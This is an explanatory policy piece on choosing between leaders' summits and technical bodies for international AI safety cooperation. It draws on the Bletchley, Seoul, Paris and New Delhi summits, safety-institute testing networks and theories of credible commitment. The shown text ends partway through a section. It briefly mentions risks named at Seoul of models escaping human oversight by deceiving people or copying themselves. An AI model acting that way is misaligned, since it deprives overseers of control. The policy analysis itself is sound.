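# Leaders' Summits or Technical Bodies: Choosing the Venue for International AI Safety Work

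## The two kinds of venue and the dispute between them

In international AI safety work, governments cooperate to address the dangers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable systems of the day. The dangers governments have described in writing include models that help someone make a biological weapon and models that evade human control. Since November 2023, presidents and prime ministers have discussed these dangers at a series of summits, while civil servants, engineers and scientists have worked on them in smaller, less public bodies. A government with a particular piece of work, such as a common method for testing new models or a promise to hold back a dangerous one, has to take it to one kind of venue or the other, and people who know these meetings well disagree about which.

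A leader-level venue is a meeting in which heads of state or government personally take part and endorse the result. A technical venue is a standing body or working group of officials, engineers or scientists that produces tests, methods, standards or assessments rather than political declarations. Meetings of ministers fall somewhere between the two.

### Who meets, and what they can issue

Both leaders and ministers took part in the Seoul summit of May 2024. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, which the Australian Government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The declaration uses mild verbs for what the leaders do, such as "recognize", "support" and "advocate for", and none of them appears to have given up money or freedom of action by agreeing to it.

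Leaders can also issue a mandate, which may matter more. The same leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). According to a UK government press release, they reached that agreement in the leaders' own session.

A day after the leaders' statement at Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed one that was longer and, in places, more specific. They named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: giving real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds above which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals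 ready before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented that plan as the main news of the day.

The level below ministers consists of officials, most importantly those at the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Several have dropped "safety" from their names; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The network of institutes that the leaders had asked for first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it committed in its mission statement to aligning its members' research, testing and guidance. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in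 AI measurement*.

A body of this kind issues test results or, more often, methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and human annotators then reviewed the same material. Britain's institute led a second strand on cybersecurity. Because agent testing is so new, the participants cared less about the models' scores than about the problems that arise in testing. The exercise's results and methods do not oblige any company or government to act.

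Finally, scientists can issue an assessment. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), 75 experts oversee the report, and 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union support it. The report collects evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Governments can choose whether to use this evidence. The ministers at Seoul "noted" the interim edition and resolved to work on further ones.

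### The four summits

In most of this debate, the leader-level venue is the AI summit series. The United States, China and others signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023 that acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. AI companies added commitments on safety testing in Seoul in May 2024. The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris renamed it an "action" summit and shifted its focus towards investment and opportunity, which RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described as a pivot to boosterism. The Indian hosts of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi called it an "impact" summit and divided it into seven working groups, only one of which dealt with safety. The next summit is due to take place in Geneva in June 2027.

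*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) traces the summits' drift through their titles, from "safety" to "action" to "impact". It also gives their attendance as about 100 people at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. The last figure is hardly comparable with the others, since New Delhi was the first of the summits that people could attend without an invitation, but it was clearly a different kind of meeting.

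### The case for leaders

The argument for leaders' summits is that cooperation on AI safety will eventually require promises that only a head of government can approve. These are promises that a government would lose something by making or breaking, such as money, freedom of action or standing. Examples would be letting a foreign institute examine a national company's unreleased model, or agreeing to forgo a military use of AI. An official cannot approve such promises because the loss falls on the trade ministry, the defence ministry or the treasury, and only the head of government can overrule all of them.

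The argument continues that a meeting of leaders is a good way to get that consent, because it sets a public deadline for ministries at home to settle their disagreements. It also gives more bargaining power to the sherpa, the official who negotiates a summit's results on behalf of a head of government. Velasco and colleagues observe that when the host's leader is visibly involved, sherpas can use the event's prestige to get commitments from other participants. They also credit the involvement of heads of state with prompting companies to act and giving the safety teams inside those companies more influence. Leaders' meetings can attract company heads too. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) recounts that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral joined the heads of government at the G7 meeting in Évian in June 2026.

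The last link concerns emergencies, because if a dangerous system gets loose, someone must be able to commit a whole government within hours. An incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious event involving AI, is of little use if the person who answers needs permission to act. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes an unnamed expert on international governance. He thought the most important thing about the New Delhi summit was that it took place at all, because governments that need to act together after a future disaster will be glad to have a forum that already exists.

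Several facts affect how much weight to give Velasco and colleagues' memo. It has thirty authors, with the proviso that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. They wrote it before the Paris summit, when the series had held only two meetings and both looked like successes. Henry de Zoete, one of the primary authors, had led Britain's work on Bletchley and served as its co-lead sherpa for Seoul, so he knows from the inside how a sherpa uses a summit, but he is also judging his own work. The group's support for involving leaders is also qualified. They want a small core group of countries that lead in AI, and they warn that a series shaped by each host's leader will lack continuity, which was a fairly accurate forecast of what happened next.

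The most prominent recent call for leaders to take up AI came from António Costa, the president of the European Council, who convened the EU's heads of government in Dublin on 13 November 2026. In a letter quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that a first dedicated discussion "at leaders' level" was now needed. He cited the speed of AI development, the opportunities it offers and its effect on economies and societies, but did not make the argument above that only leaders can bind their countries. According to dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the leaders were also to discuss how Europe could contribute to governing the safety of advanced AI with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI.

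Hinton urged the leaders in Dublin to begin building global governance, according to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, whose remarks to reporters appear in LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The limited result is understandable, since informal meetings are for reflection, but Dublin shows that bringing leaders together does not guarantee that they will commit to something.

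### The case for technical bodies

The argument for technical bodies is that nobody yet knows how to test an AI agent reliably, so leaders cannot promise to hold models to a standard that does not yet exist. Developing one takes years of repeated trials, preferably by the same people. Summits are badly suited to that work because each host rewrites the agenda.

Leaders' attention also shifts for reasons that have little to do with the size of the danger. Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, in which public concern about a problem rises sharply and then fades, whether or not anyone has solved it. Abhishek Singh, one of the organisers of the New Delhi summit, described something similar when he told Transformer that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and that over two years "the worst has not come true". Transformer reported in the same article that Anthropic and OpenAI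 had just warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Party politics is a further hazard, because new leaders have a reason to drop work that carries a predecessor's name, and in some capitals the term "AI safety" is now associated with one political side. A body that publishes test methods is less exposed to these political pressures.

The argument's boldest claim is that scientists from hostile countries may agree on a measurement when their governments could not agree on a policy. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which the London institute Chatham House published during the New Delhi summit, credits venues led by scientists, such as the International AI Safety Report, with a "strong depoliticizing effect" that builds trust in their findings across geopolitical divides. Governments depoliticize work by handing it to experts and keeping it out of party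 and diplomatic contests. Chatham House expects solutions to come from smaller expert or regional gatherings, championed by states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland. Large meetings would later spread the solutions that had worked.

Chatham House offers this as a forecast in a short commentary, supported by examples of promising efforts rather than a record of results. It concedes that many governance efforts are non-starters without the United States and China, and the United States did not back the scientists' report. The concession weakens its case, because experts can work around disputes between governments only as long as those governments allow it.

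People in this dispute also sometimes confuse the rank of the participants with the size of the meeting. Chatham House criticized the New Delhi summit for being too crowded and having too many agendas, which is a complaint about size. That criticism would apply equally to a technical body with a hundred members and no common purpose, but much of it would not apply to a small meeting of leaders, such as the eleven-participant leaders' session at Seoul. The claim that "summits don't work" could be an objection to either rank or size, so readers should check which is meant.

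### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute concerns facts, and evidence could narrow it.

Hardly anyone thinks that an institute's director could bind a treasury, but people disagree about how much safety work needs someone who can commit a government. Comparing test methods probably does not, while a promise to stop training a model surely does. Testing the claim about authority therefore requires deciding which safety work needs a head of government. Whether leaders use the authority they have is a separate question, which can be tested by looking at what they have promised and kept since Bletchley.

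A leader can decide in an afternoon but may wait months for the next summit. The Bletchley and Seoul summits were six months apart, and New Delhi and Geneva will be sixteen months apart. Technical bodies are not obviously faster. The institutes ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later published one. The institutes' output since July 2025 bears on whether technical bodies work as steadily as their advocates say. A crisis is a different test because hours matter and the question becomes who may act without asking permission.

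The claim that technical bodies outlast a change of government is central to the case for them. It was tested when an administration hostile to much of the safety agenda took office in Washington in January 2025. The network carried on, but the United States did not take part in the network's third exercise. This could be a sign of resilience or of the slow loss of its most important member, and how much protection technical work needs from fading attention and partisan backlash depends on which it is.

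Evidence about which venue gets better results cannot settle who ought to decide. In many countries voters can remove a head of government but not the engineers who design a test, which favours leaders' summits. But a leaders' meeting is accountable only to voters in the countries that attend. Velasco and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between legitimacy, by which they mean broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority, and the capacity to reach a concrete result. They lean towards a small group. Velasco defended this choice to Transformer by asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the other end of AI development. Alanoca and Okolo object that the New Delhi summit kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the day the technology chief executives attended, and that its dates clashed with the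 Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. They think a smaller meeting would exclude even more people.

Technical venues have the same problem, so it remains in dispute whether depoliticizing removes the politics or only hides it. Somebody still chooses which risks to test for and in which languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records, institute by institute, who had authority over the design of the three joint exercises and who ran the models, among other things. Those are questions about power. Chatham House also warns that small gatherings may reproduce the inequalities of large ones.

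### Which level should lead

Still, few of the people involved want only leaders' summits or only technical bodies. Velasco and colleagues would keep an annual summit and add interim meetings of ministers and technical experts, with regular links to the institutes' network. Their two-track proposal would split the series into a small group on advanced AI and a broad group on public benefit. Chatham House wants large gatherings to take up what small ones have tested. At the Seoul summit, leaders assigned work to institutes.

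The two designs differ in whether the political or the technical work comes first. Velasco and colleagues put the summit at the centre and use technical meetings to check progress on its promises and prepare its next session. In Chatham House's design, the experts start first and seek political backing once they have something that works. The difference matters when leaders lose interest. A technical meeting whose job is to prepare a summit has little to do if the host turns the summit into a trade fair. Experts who work independently can continue, but they may finish a sound method that no government adopts. Anyone who proposes to join leaders' meetings to technical bodies has to say which of these two failures they would rather risk.

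## Deciding which safety work needs a head of government

However a government links leaders' summits and technical bodies, it first has to decide which work to send to each. The most useful way to sort the work is by the authority it needs, which depends on who at home could block a commitment and how much the government would gain by breaking it. Political scientists developed most of the relevant theory for wars, trade talks and financial regulation, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

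### What makes a promise believable

Suppose a prime minister promises to limit how powerful a model her country's companies may train. Other governments have to decide whether to believe her, knowing that the promise was easy to make and might be profitable to break. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties that domestic audiences such as voters will impose later if the leaders do not follow through. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

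The prime minister would tie her hands by announcing the limit on television, because the opposition could then embarrass her for dropping it. She would sink costs by paying for a large testing institute before any other country did. That spending would show that she is serious now, but it wouldn't give her much reason to keep the promise next year, since the money is gone either way.

Some invented numbers illustrate why the rank of the person making a promise matters. A promise holds if the damage from breaking it exceeds the gain. Suppose a country would gain 5 by abandoning a limit it had promised to keep, because its companies could then overtake foreign rivals. If an official made the promise, the damage from breaking it might be 1, mostly embarrassment among foreign colleagues. If the head of government made it in public, the damage might be 8, so only the leader's promise would hold.

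Rank matters much less when a government has little to gain by cheating. A government that had agreed to report test results in a common format might gain 0.5 by abandoning it, and the official's loss of 1 would be enough to prevent that.

Leaders also leave office. If the prime minister has a one-in-two chance of leaving before the test comes, and her successor would lose nothing by breaking her word, the expected penalty for breaking the promise is half of 8 plus half of 0, or 4. That is less than the gain of 5, so on average the promise fails. She would need a better than 62.5% chance of staying in office for it to hold. But the prime minister herself would still keep the promise and her successor would break it, so a foreign government that relies on it is in effect betting on the outcome of an election.

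One remedy is to write the promise into law, because any successor would then have to win a public vote to repeal it. Suppose that whoever is in office would lose 2 by repealing the law. A successor would still repeal it, because breaking the promise would bring a gain of 5. This is true even though the expected loss from breaking the promise rises to 6 (half of 10 plus half of 2), which is more than the gain. The law would protect the promise under both leaders only if repealing it meant a loss of more than 5.

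A budget that runs for several years helps in a different way: beyond the sunk cost of money already spent, it creates staff and contractors who will resist losing the money still to come. A standing body can instead reduce the gain from cheating, for example if its inspectors would notice a secret breach within weeks. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes institutions as working through both of Fearon's mechanisms, since they can create commitments or serve as costly signals. Partners therefore need to know whether a government that joins a testing network is binding itself or only showing goodwill.

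Scholars disagree about how often leaders tie their hands. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that they avoid it, mainly using evidence from Cold War crises. He says states prefer flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. His cases concern war, where being stuck with a commitment can be disastrous. A promise to share test results carries no such risk, but a limit on AI development might, at least for a government that expects AI to decide which country is strongest. If Reiter is right, leaders will be least willing to bind themselves on the items that most need their authority.

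Despite that reluctance, the signals can be useful when leaders do send them. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, in which both kinds of signal affected how the politicians judged a leader's resolve. Survey responses are weaker evidence than behaviour in a real crisis, but few experiments of this kind reach people who have held power.

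### Who can deliver a promise at home

Leaders may also be unable to keep promises they want to keep. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the ministries, legislators and interest groups whose support they need at home. Putnam calls the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so a smaller win-set makes agreement less likely.

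He also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator cannot get the agreement approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Approval need not involve a vote, since a ministry can also block an agreement by withholding its cooperation. The director of an AI safety institute might sincerely promise foreign colleagues early access to a new model, but the trade ministry or the intelligence services might then refuse to allow it.

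Heads of government are better placed to prevent this. Putnam expects high-ranking negotiators to have more favours to hand out at home and more goodwill to draw on, which is why foreigners prefer to deal with them. His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1% of national output, Jimmy Carter agreed to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth. The governments carried out virtually all of the package.

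The Bonn deal traded German spending for American oil prices, which no finance official could have done because the subjects belonged to different ministries in different countries. Leaders working on AI could make similar trades, such as relaxing export controls on chips in return for inspections of data centres, while a testing institute can offer little besides tests. But Bonn is a favourable example. Putnam calls it the clearest case up to then of a summit that left everyone happier, and he accepts that it is hard to know what the governments would have done without it.

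Taking an item to leaders can also make agreement harder. According to Putnam, politicizing an issue often rouses groups that are less worried about failing to reach an agreement, which narrows the range of deals that could win approval at home. He thinks this reduced both sides' room to negotiate over the Panama Canal. He expects central banks insulated from political pressure to find monetary cooperation easier, though he leaves open whether that insulation is democratic. An obscure agreement on how to test chatbots might pass easily, but the opposition might object if a president announced it. Governments therefore have a reason to keep an item at the lowest level that can deliver it.

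### What officials can settle among themselves

The case for the lowest level predates both AI and Putnam's theory. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany proposed that states cooperate through separate agencies, each responsible for a practical task such as transport or communications and given only the powers that task required. Mitrany hoped that habits of working together would gradually make conflict between states less likely, without states first having to settle who was sovereign over what. This approach became known as functionalism, because an agency's function determines its form.

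Functionalism supports sorting AI work item by item, but it is less helpful for tasks that are themselves part of a struggle for power, as testing a model's ability to attack computer networks might be. Ernst Haas, who adapted functionalist ideas to European integration in the 1950s, gave more weight to parties and interest groups. He also described "spillover", in which cooperation in one area creates pressure for cooperation in others. Putnam recounts that this line of research stalled when European integration did, which is some reason to doubt that technical cooperation grows into political agreement by itself.

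In *The Real New World Order* (1997), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter described a looser arrangement, in which courts, regulators and legislatures were dealing directly with their counterparts in other countries without waiting for their foreign ministries. She developed the argument in *A New World Order* (2004), which groups these networks by whether they exchange information, help members enforce the law, or harmonize rules. Members cannot give each other orders, so they rely on persuasion and expertise. An official who accepts an idea can then use her legal powers at home to carry it out.

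The US Securities and Exchange Commission used such a network to spread its methods, signing memoranda of understanding with foreign regulators and training hundreds of their staff each year. American competition authorities also preferred a network to a treaty. The United States disagreed with many of its trading partners on competition policy and, in Slaughter's view, had much to lose in multilateral negotiations. An informal network let its officials cooperate despite those disagreements.

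The SEC's experience also shows that officials cannot carry out some agreements without new legal powers. When a foreign regulator agreed to adopt American-style rules but lacked the authority to do so, the SEC generally asked it to obtain legislation. AI safety institutes will reach this limit sooner if they have few legal powers. An institute that can test models only with companies' permission can persuade its foreign counterparts to adopt a better test, but it cannot require a company to pass it.

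Slaughter admits that she cannot systematically support her claims about the impact of networks and has to generalize from clusters of examples. In several of these examples, much of what spread through the network came from one powerful regulator. Her book is therefore better evidence that officials can cooperate without their leaders than that they can cooperate as equals or keep cooperating when the strongest country loses interest.

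### Four questions for sorting the work

Four questions follow from this theory. They are this reference's own synthesis, and none of the authors above proposed them as a test.

1. Does the item bind several ministries or the military? If it does, an official from one ministry cannot deliver the others, and the promise may fail through involuntary defection.
2. Does it give something up? The more a government sacrifices, the more it gains by cheating, and the higher the cost of breaking the promise has to be.
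3. Will it need frequent revision? Leaders meet too rarely to keep a document up to date when the technology changes every few months.
4. Is the answer a matter of fact? A head of government has no special ability to say whether a test measures what it claims to measure.

An item needs political authority if it binds several ministries or requires the government to give something up. An item that needs frequent revision or depends on a factual question belongs with a technical body. Many items have features of both, and governments should split these so that politicians decide the principle and a technical body maintains the details. The table applies the questions to eight items. The answers are judgements about a typical country with its own AI developers.

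| Item | Binds several ministries or the military? | Gives something up? | Needs frequent revision? | Matter of fact? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | Rarely | Very little | Yes | Mostly | Technical body |
| Scientific assessment of risks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Technical body |
| Method for checking how much computing power a company used | Sometimes | Some secrecy | Yes | Yes | Technical body, after security clearance |
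| Incident report | Often | Some secrecy and reputation | The form does | Mostly | Technical body for the form; political authority, given in advance, for sending it |
| Foreign access to models before release | Often | Commercial and security secrets | The procedures do | No | Ministers, or leaders if ministries disagree; institutes run the tests |
| Budget for joint testing | Yes | Money | Every year or few years | No | Finance and science ministers; leaders if they cannot agree |
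| Limit on development | Yes | Commercial and military advantage | The technical definition does | No | Leaders, followed by law; a technical body for the definition |
| Rule on military use | Yes | Freedom of action | Seldom | No | Leaders |

A yes in the second column does not always require a head of government. If two ministries agree, their ministers can sign. A leader is needed when the ministries disagree, or when the promise commits the country to so much that other countries would not believe it from a minister. Ministers can therefore agree to a modest testing budget, even though it binds the treasury.

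The risk thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul are harder to assign to one venue. Experiments can at least partly show how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but how much help is too much depends on what risk a society will accept and what benefits it would give up. Leaving the whole question to scientists would hide a political choice in a technical document, but politicians working alone would probably set a threshold that nobody could measure.

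The answers also vary by country. A state without frontier developers gives up very little by agreeing to limit development, so a junior minister could sign for it. In the United States, the same limit might need the president's approval. Putnam expects more self-sufficient countries, which lose less without an agreement, to make fewer international agreements and drive harder bargains over them. He also observes that diplomats have good reason to refuse to negotiate with someone of lower rank. The country with the most to give up will therefore often set the level of the meeting.

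### Technical work that needs political clearance

A technical item can look harmless in the table and still expose secrets, especially when the partner is a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem with the United States and China mainly in mind. It considers four areas of work:

- verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system or the hardware behind it;
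- protocols, meaning written procedures and standards;
- infrastructure, such as shared computers and software;
- evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and how safe they are.

For each area, the authors ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. This is a reason to doubt that cooperation should start with testing, which is the main work of the AI safety institutes.

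Sharing evaluation methods with a rival is risky because good testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also improve the model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their systems. A country that shares its best methods for testing dangerous abilities may teach its rival how to produce those abilities. Tests of cyberattack skills could also reveal sensitive information. Tests for false or biased content mostly avoid these problems, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on such subjects.

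Even the easier areas carry risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to check its computing power may also learn how its owners protect it. A rival that helps to design a verification tool could hide a back door in it and later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues think that developing such tools in the open, with rewards for people who find flaws, would reduce that danger. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but limited what they could learn by fixing the resolution of their sensors in advance. Sharing protocols reveals less, because most of their content is already widely known, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols may become more politicized than the other areas, which would lower their scientific quality somewhat.

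These are relative judgements by a group of researchers, who did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation or name the best areas for it. They are enough to show that an institute's director should not decide alone what to share with a rival. The decision also belongs to the people responsible for defence and intelligence, who may well disagree with the institute and with one another.

A government could give clearance without a summit, however. It could approve a list of permitted subjects and a rule about who may see the results once, then let its scientists work within those limits. It would need to decide again when the list changed or a test produced an unexpected result. The list could be much longer for work between close allies. The American and British institutes, for example, have tested unreleased models together, which would be far harder to arrange between the United States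 and China.

The record of the United States and China fits the table reasonably well. Bucknall and colleagues find that researchers in the two countries cooperate extensively, including on AI safety, while their governments have cooperated much less. The most notable government agreement they list concerns military use. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

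### Whether leaders only sign what sherpas have settled

Officials known as sherpas settle most of a summit's text before leaders meet. A sceptic could therefore say that officials do the work at both summits and technical bodies, and that leaders add only formal approval and publicity. If leaders never decided anything, it would make little sense to ask which work needs them.

The preparations for Bonn partly support the sceptic. Months before the summit, officials in Schmidt's own office and the economics ministry had argued privately for more stimulus. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil imports. Schmidt posed as reluctant in public, and his closest advisers suspected that he was letting himself be pushed into a policy he already favoured.

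But those officials had been losing the argument at home. The German finance ministry, the central bank and a party in the governing coalition opposed the stimulus, and Congress had repeatedly blocked efforts to free oil prices. An agreement among the sherpas alone would not have weakened this opposition. Once Carter had made his pledge to other leaders, both sides within his administration treated it as important, and Putnam judges that it was instrumental in the final decision. Dieter Hiss, the German sherpa, later wrote that summits change national policy only so far as they shift public opinion and the attitudes of political groups, but that this is often enough to give a strong minority the bare majority it needs.

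Leaders can also refuse terms that most others would accept. Putnam gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which he estimates perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have ratified in 1919 with certain reservations. Britain and France were prepared to accept those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson was not, and the treaty failed in the Senate. Preparation by officials could not have replaced his consent.

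The sceptic's case is stronger when a summit text commits no one to anything difficult. Putnam thought that by the 1980s Western summits emphasized publicity over substance, which let leaders gain standing at home without having to reach a real agreement. A sherpa can check for this before the meeting by asking which ministry would refuse the text without the leader's name on it. If none would, ministers or officials could sign it themselves.

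## Getting a commitment from heads of government

The British and South Korean hosts of the first two AI summits used much the same procedure to get promises from governments and companies, and a later host could copy it. Those promises vary greatly in how much the people who made them have to do or give up, as do the promises that American and Chinese presidents have since made to each other and the one that Donald Trump obtained from AI companies at the White House.

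### From an announcement to a signature

The process starts when a leader ties their reputation to the event. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first global AI summit in June 2023, less than five months before it opened at Bletchley Park. A summit that produced nothing would have embarrassed him personally, especially because he presented it as historic. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he invoked Bletchley's wartime codebreakers and spoke of "giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe".

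The summit's date is then the sherpas' deadline. Velasco and colleagues think the regular schedule was essential for turning early discussions into firm commitments, since one summit could set a task for the next. They also saw two weaknesses in the method. It relied on hosts who could organize a complicated event quickly, and later hosts might lack the first hosts' extensive knowledge of advanced AI safety.

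The sherpas and ministers then settle on a text that a large group can accept. On the first day at Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration on the opportunities and risks of AI.

A smaller group can agree to more. On the second day, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which the governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where they safely could, with countries where companies would release the models. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers of both summits invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Leaving China out of the leaders' meetings made it easier to discuss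 tests for threats to national security, but it also meant that the United States' main rival in AI made no commitments on those tests.

The last step is to ask the companies for a pledge. At the Seoul leaders' session, held by video, company representatives presented the safety measures they had taken since Bletchley. Having to report to eleven leaders gives a company good reason to take such measures beforehand. On the same day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each company promised to publish, before the next summit, in France, a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report days before that summit and gave the summit as the occasion for it. A summit date can evidently prompt a company to report on its work,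 though reporting is easier than doing new safety work.

### What Bletchley produced

Four questions help to grade a promise made this way:

- What did the people making it give up?
- Is it in writing, so that everyone can agree on what it was?
- Does anyone check whether they keep it?
- What happened afterwards?

The first matters most, because a promise that costs nothing is hard to believe.

The Bletchley Declaration is in writing but does poorly on everything else. The countries acknowledged a set of risks and a need to cooperate, but none had to change a policy. In 2024, CSIS credited the declaration with making AI safety a firmly entrenched concern of policymakers, but that judgement looked much weaker after the Paris summit.

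The leaders' statement on testing was more concrete, although it was a chair's statement, in which the host records what the participants agreed. Governments hedged their commitments. They said they "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing and would develop shared standards "in due course". They set no deadline for any joint work.

The companies made the summit's most valuable promise outside that text. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute that access. The written statement contains no terms for access, so an outsider cannot tell whether the companies broke their promise or understood it differently. The responsible British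 ministry said the agreements just reached at Seoul "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

Two other results lasted better. Britain launched a publicly funded AI Safety Institute, which still exists, and gave it a first milestone of having a testing process ready for the next generation of models. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and its interim edition came out in time for Seoul. The British government was responsible for building the institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, but nobody was clearly responsible for the plans to "work together" on best practices.

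### What the companies promised at Seoul

As written, the promise companies made at Seoul was far more expensive than any government's at either summit. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks below its own thresholds. Keeping that promise could mean abandoning a product after spending a great deal of money on it.

The companies also kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It can change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it can withhold sensitive commercial information. It must describe how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, but no government took responsibility for checking compliance.

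*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Since these three companies had already completed the main task, what the others did is more interesting.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that 11 of the 20 had published a framework by around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, and seven had not. METR listed the other two separately because IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

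The deadline seems to have mattered. Nvidia's framework brought the total to 12 by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks that year. Most of the 12 therefore appeared in the first three months of 2025, on either side of the deadline. The number then stopped rising. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the 20 companies without a framework. The summit was not the only pressure on the companies, since European regulators were drafting a code of practice that same winter, but the timing is hard to explain without the summit.

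The eight included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the best-known AI company in France, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. The French government had an obvious opportunity to press Mistral, but either did not take it or did not succeed.

Publishing a document is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. The most demanding part is halting deployment or development. METR compared the 12 frameworks in March 2025, ten months after Seoul, and found conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. Only six of the 20 signatories had written down both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

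The quality of the companies' frameworks is also a problem. The Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 documents against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found the wording so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or determine later whether it had kept its commitments, though it allows that low scores may be natural in such a young field. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework.

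### What presidents have promised each other

Promises about military AI should be the strongest case for leaders' summits, since no technical institute can make them. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

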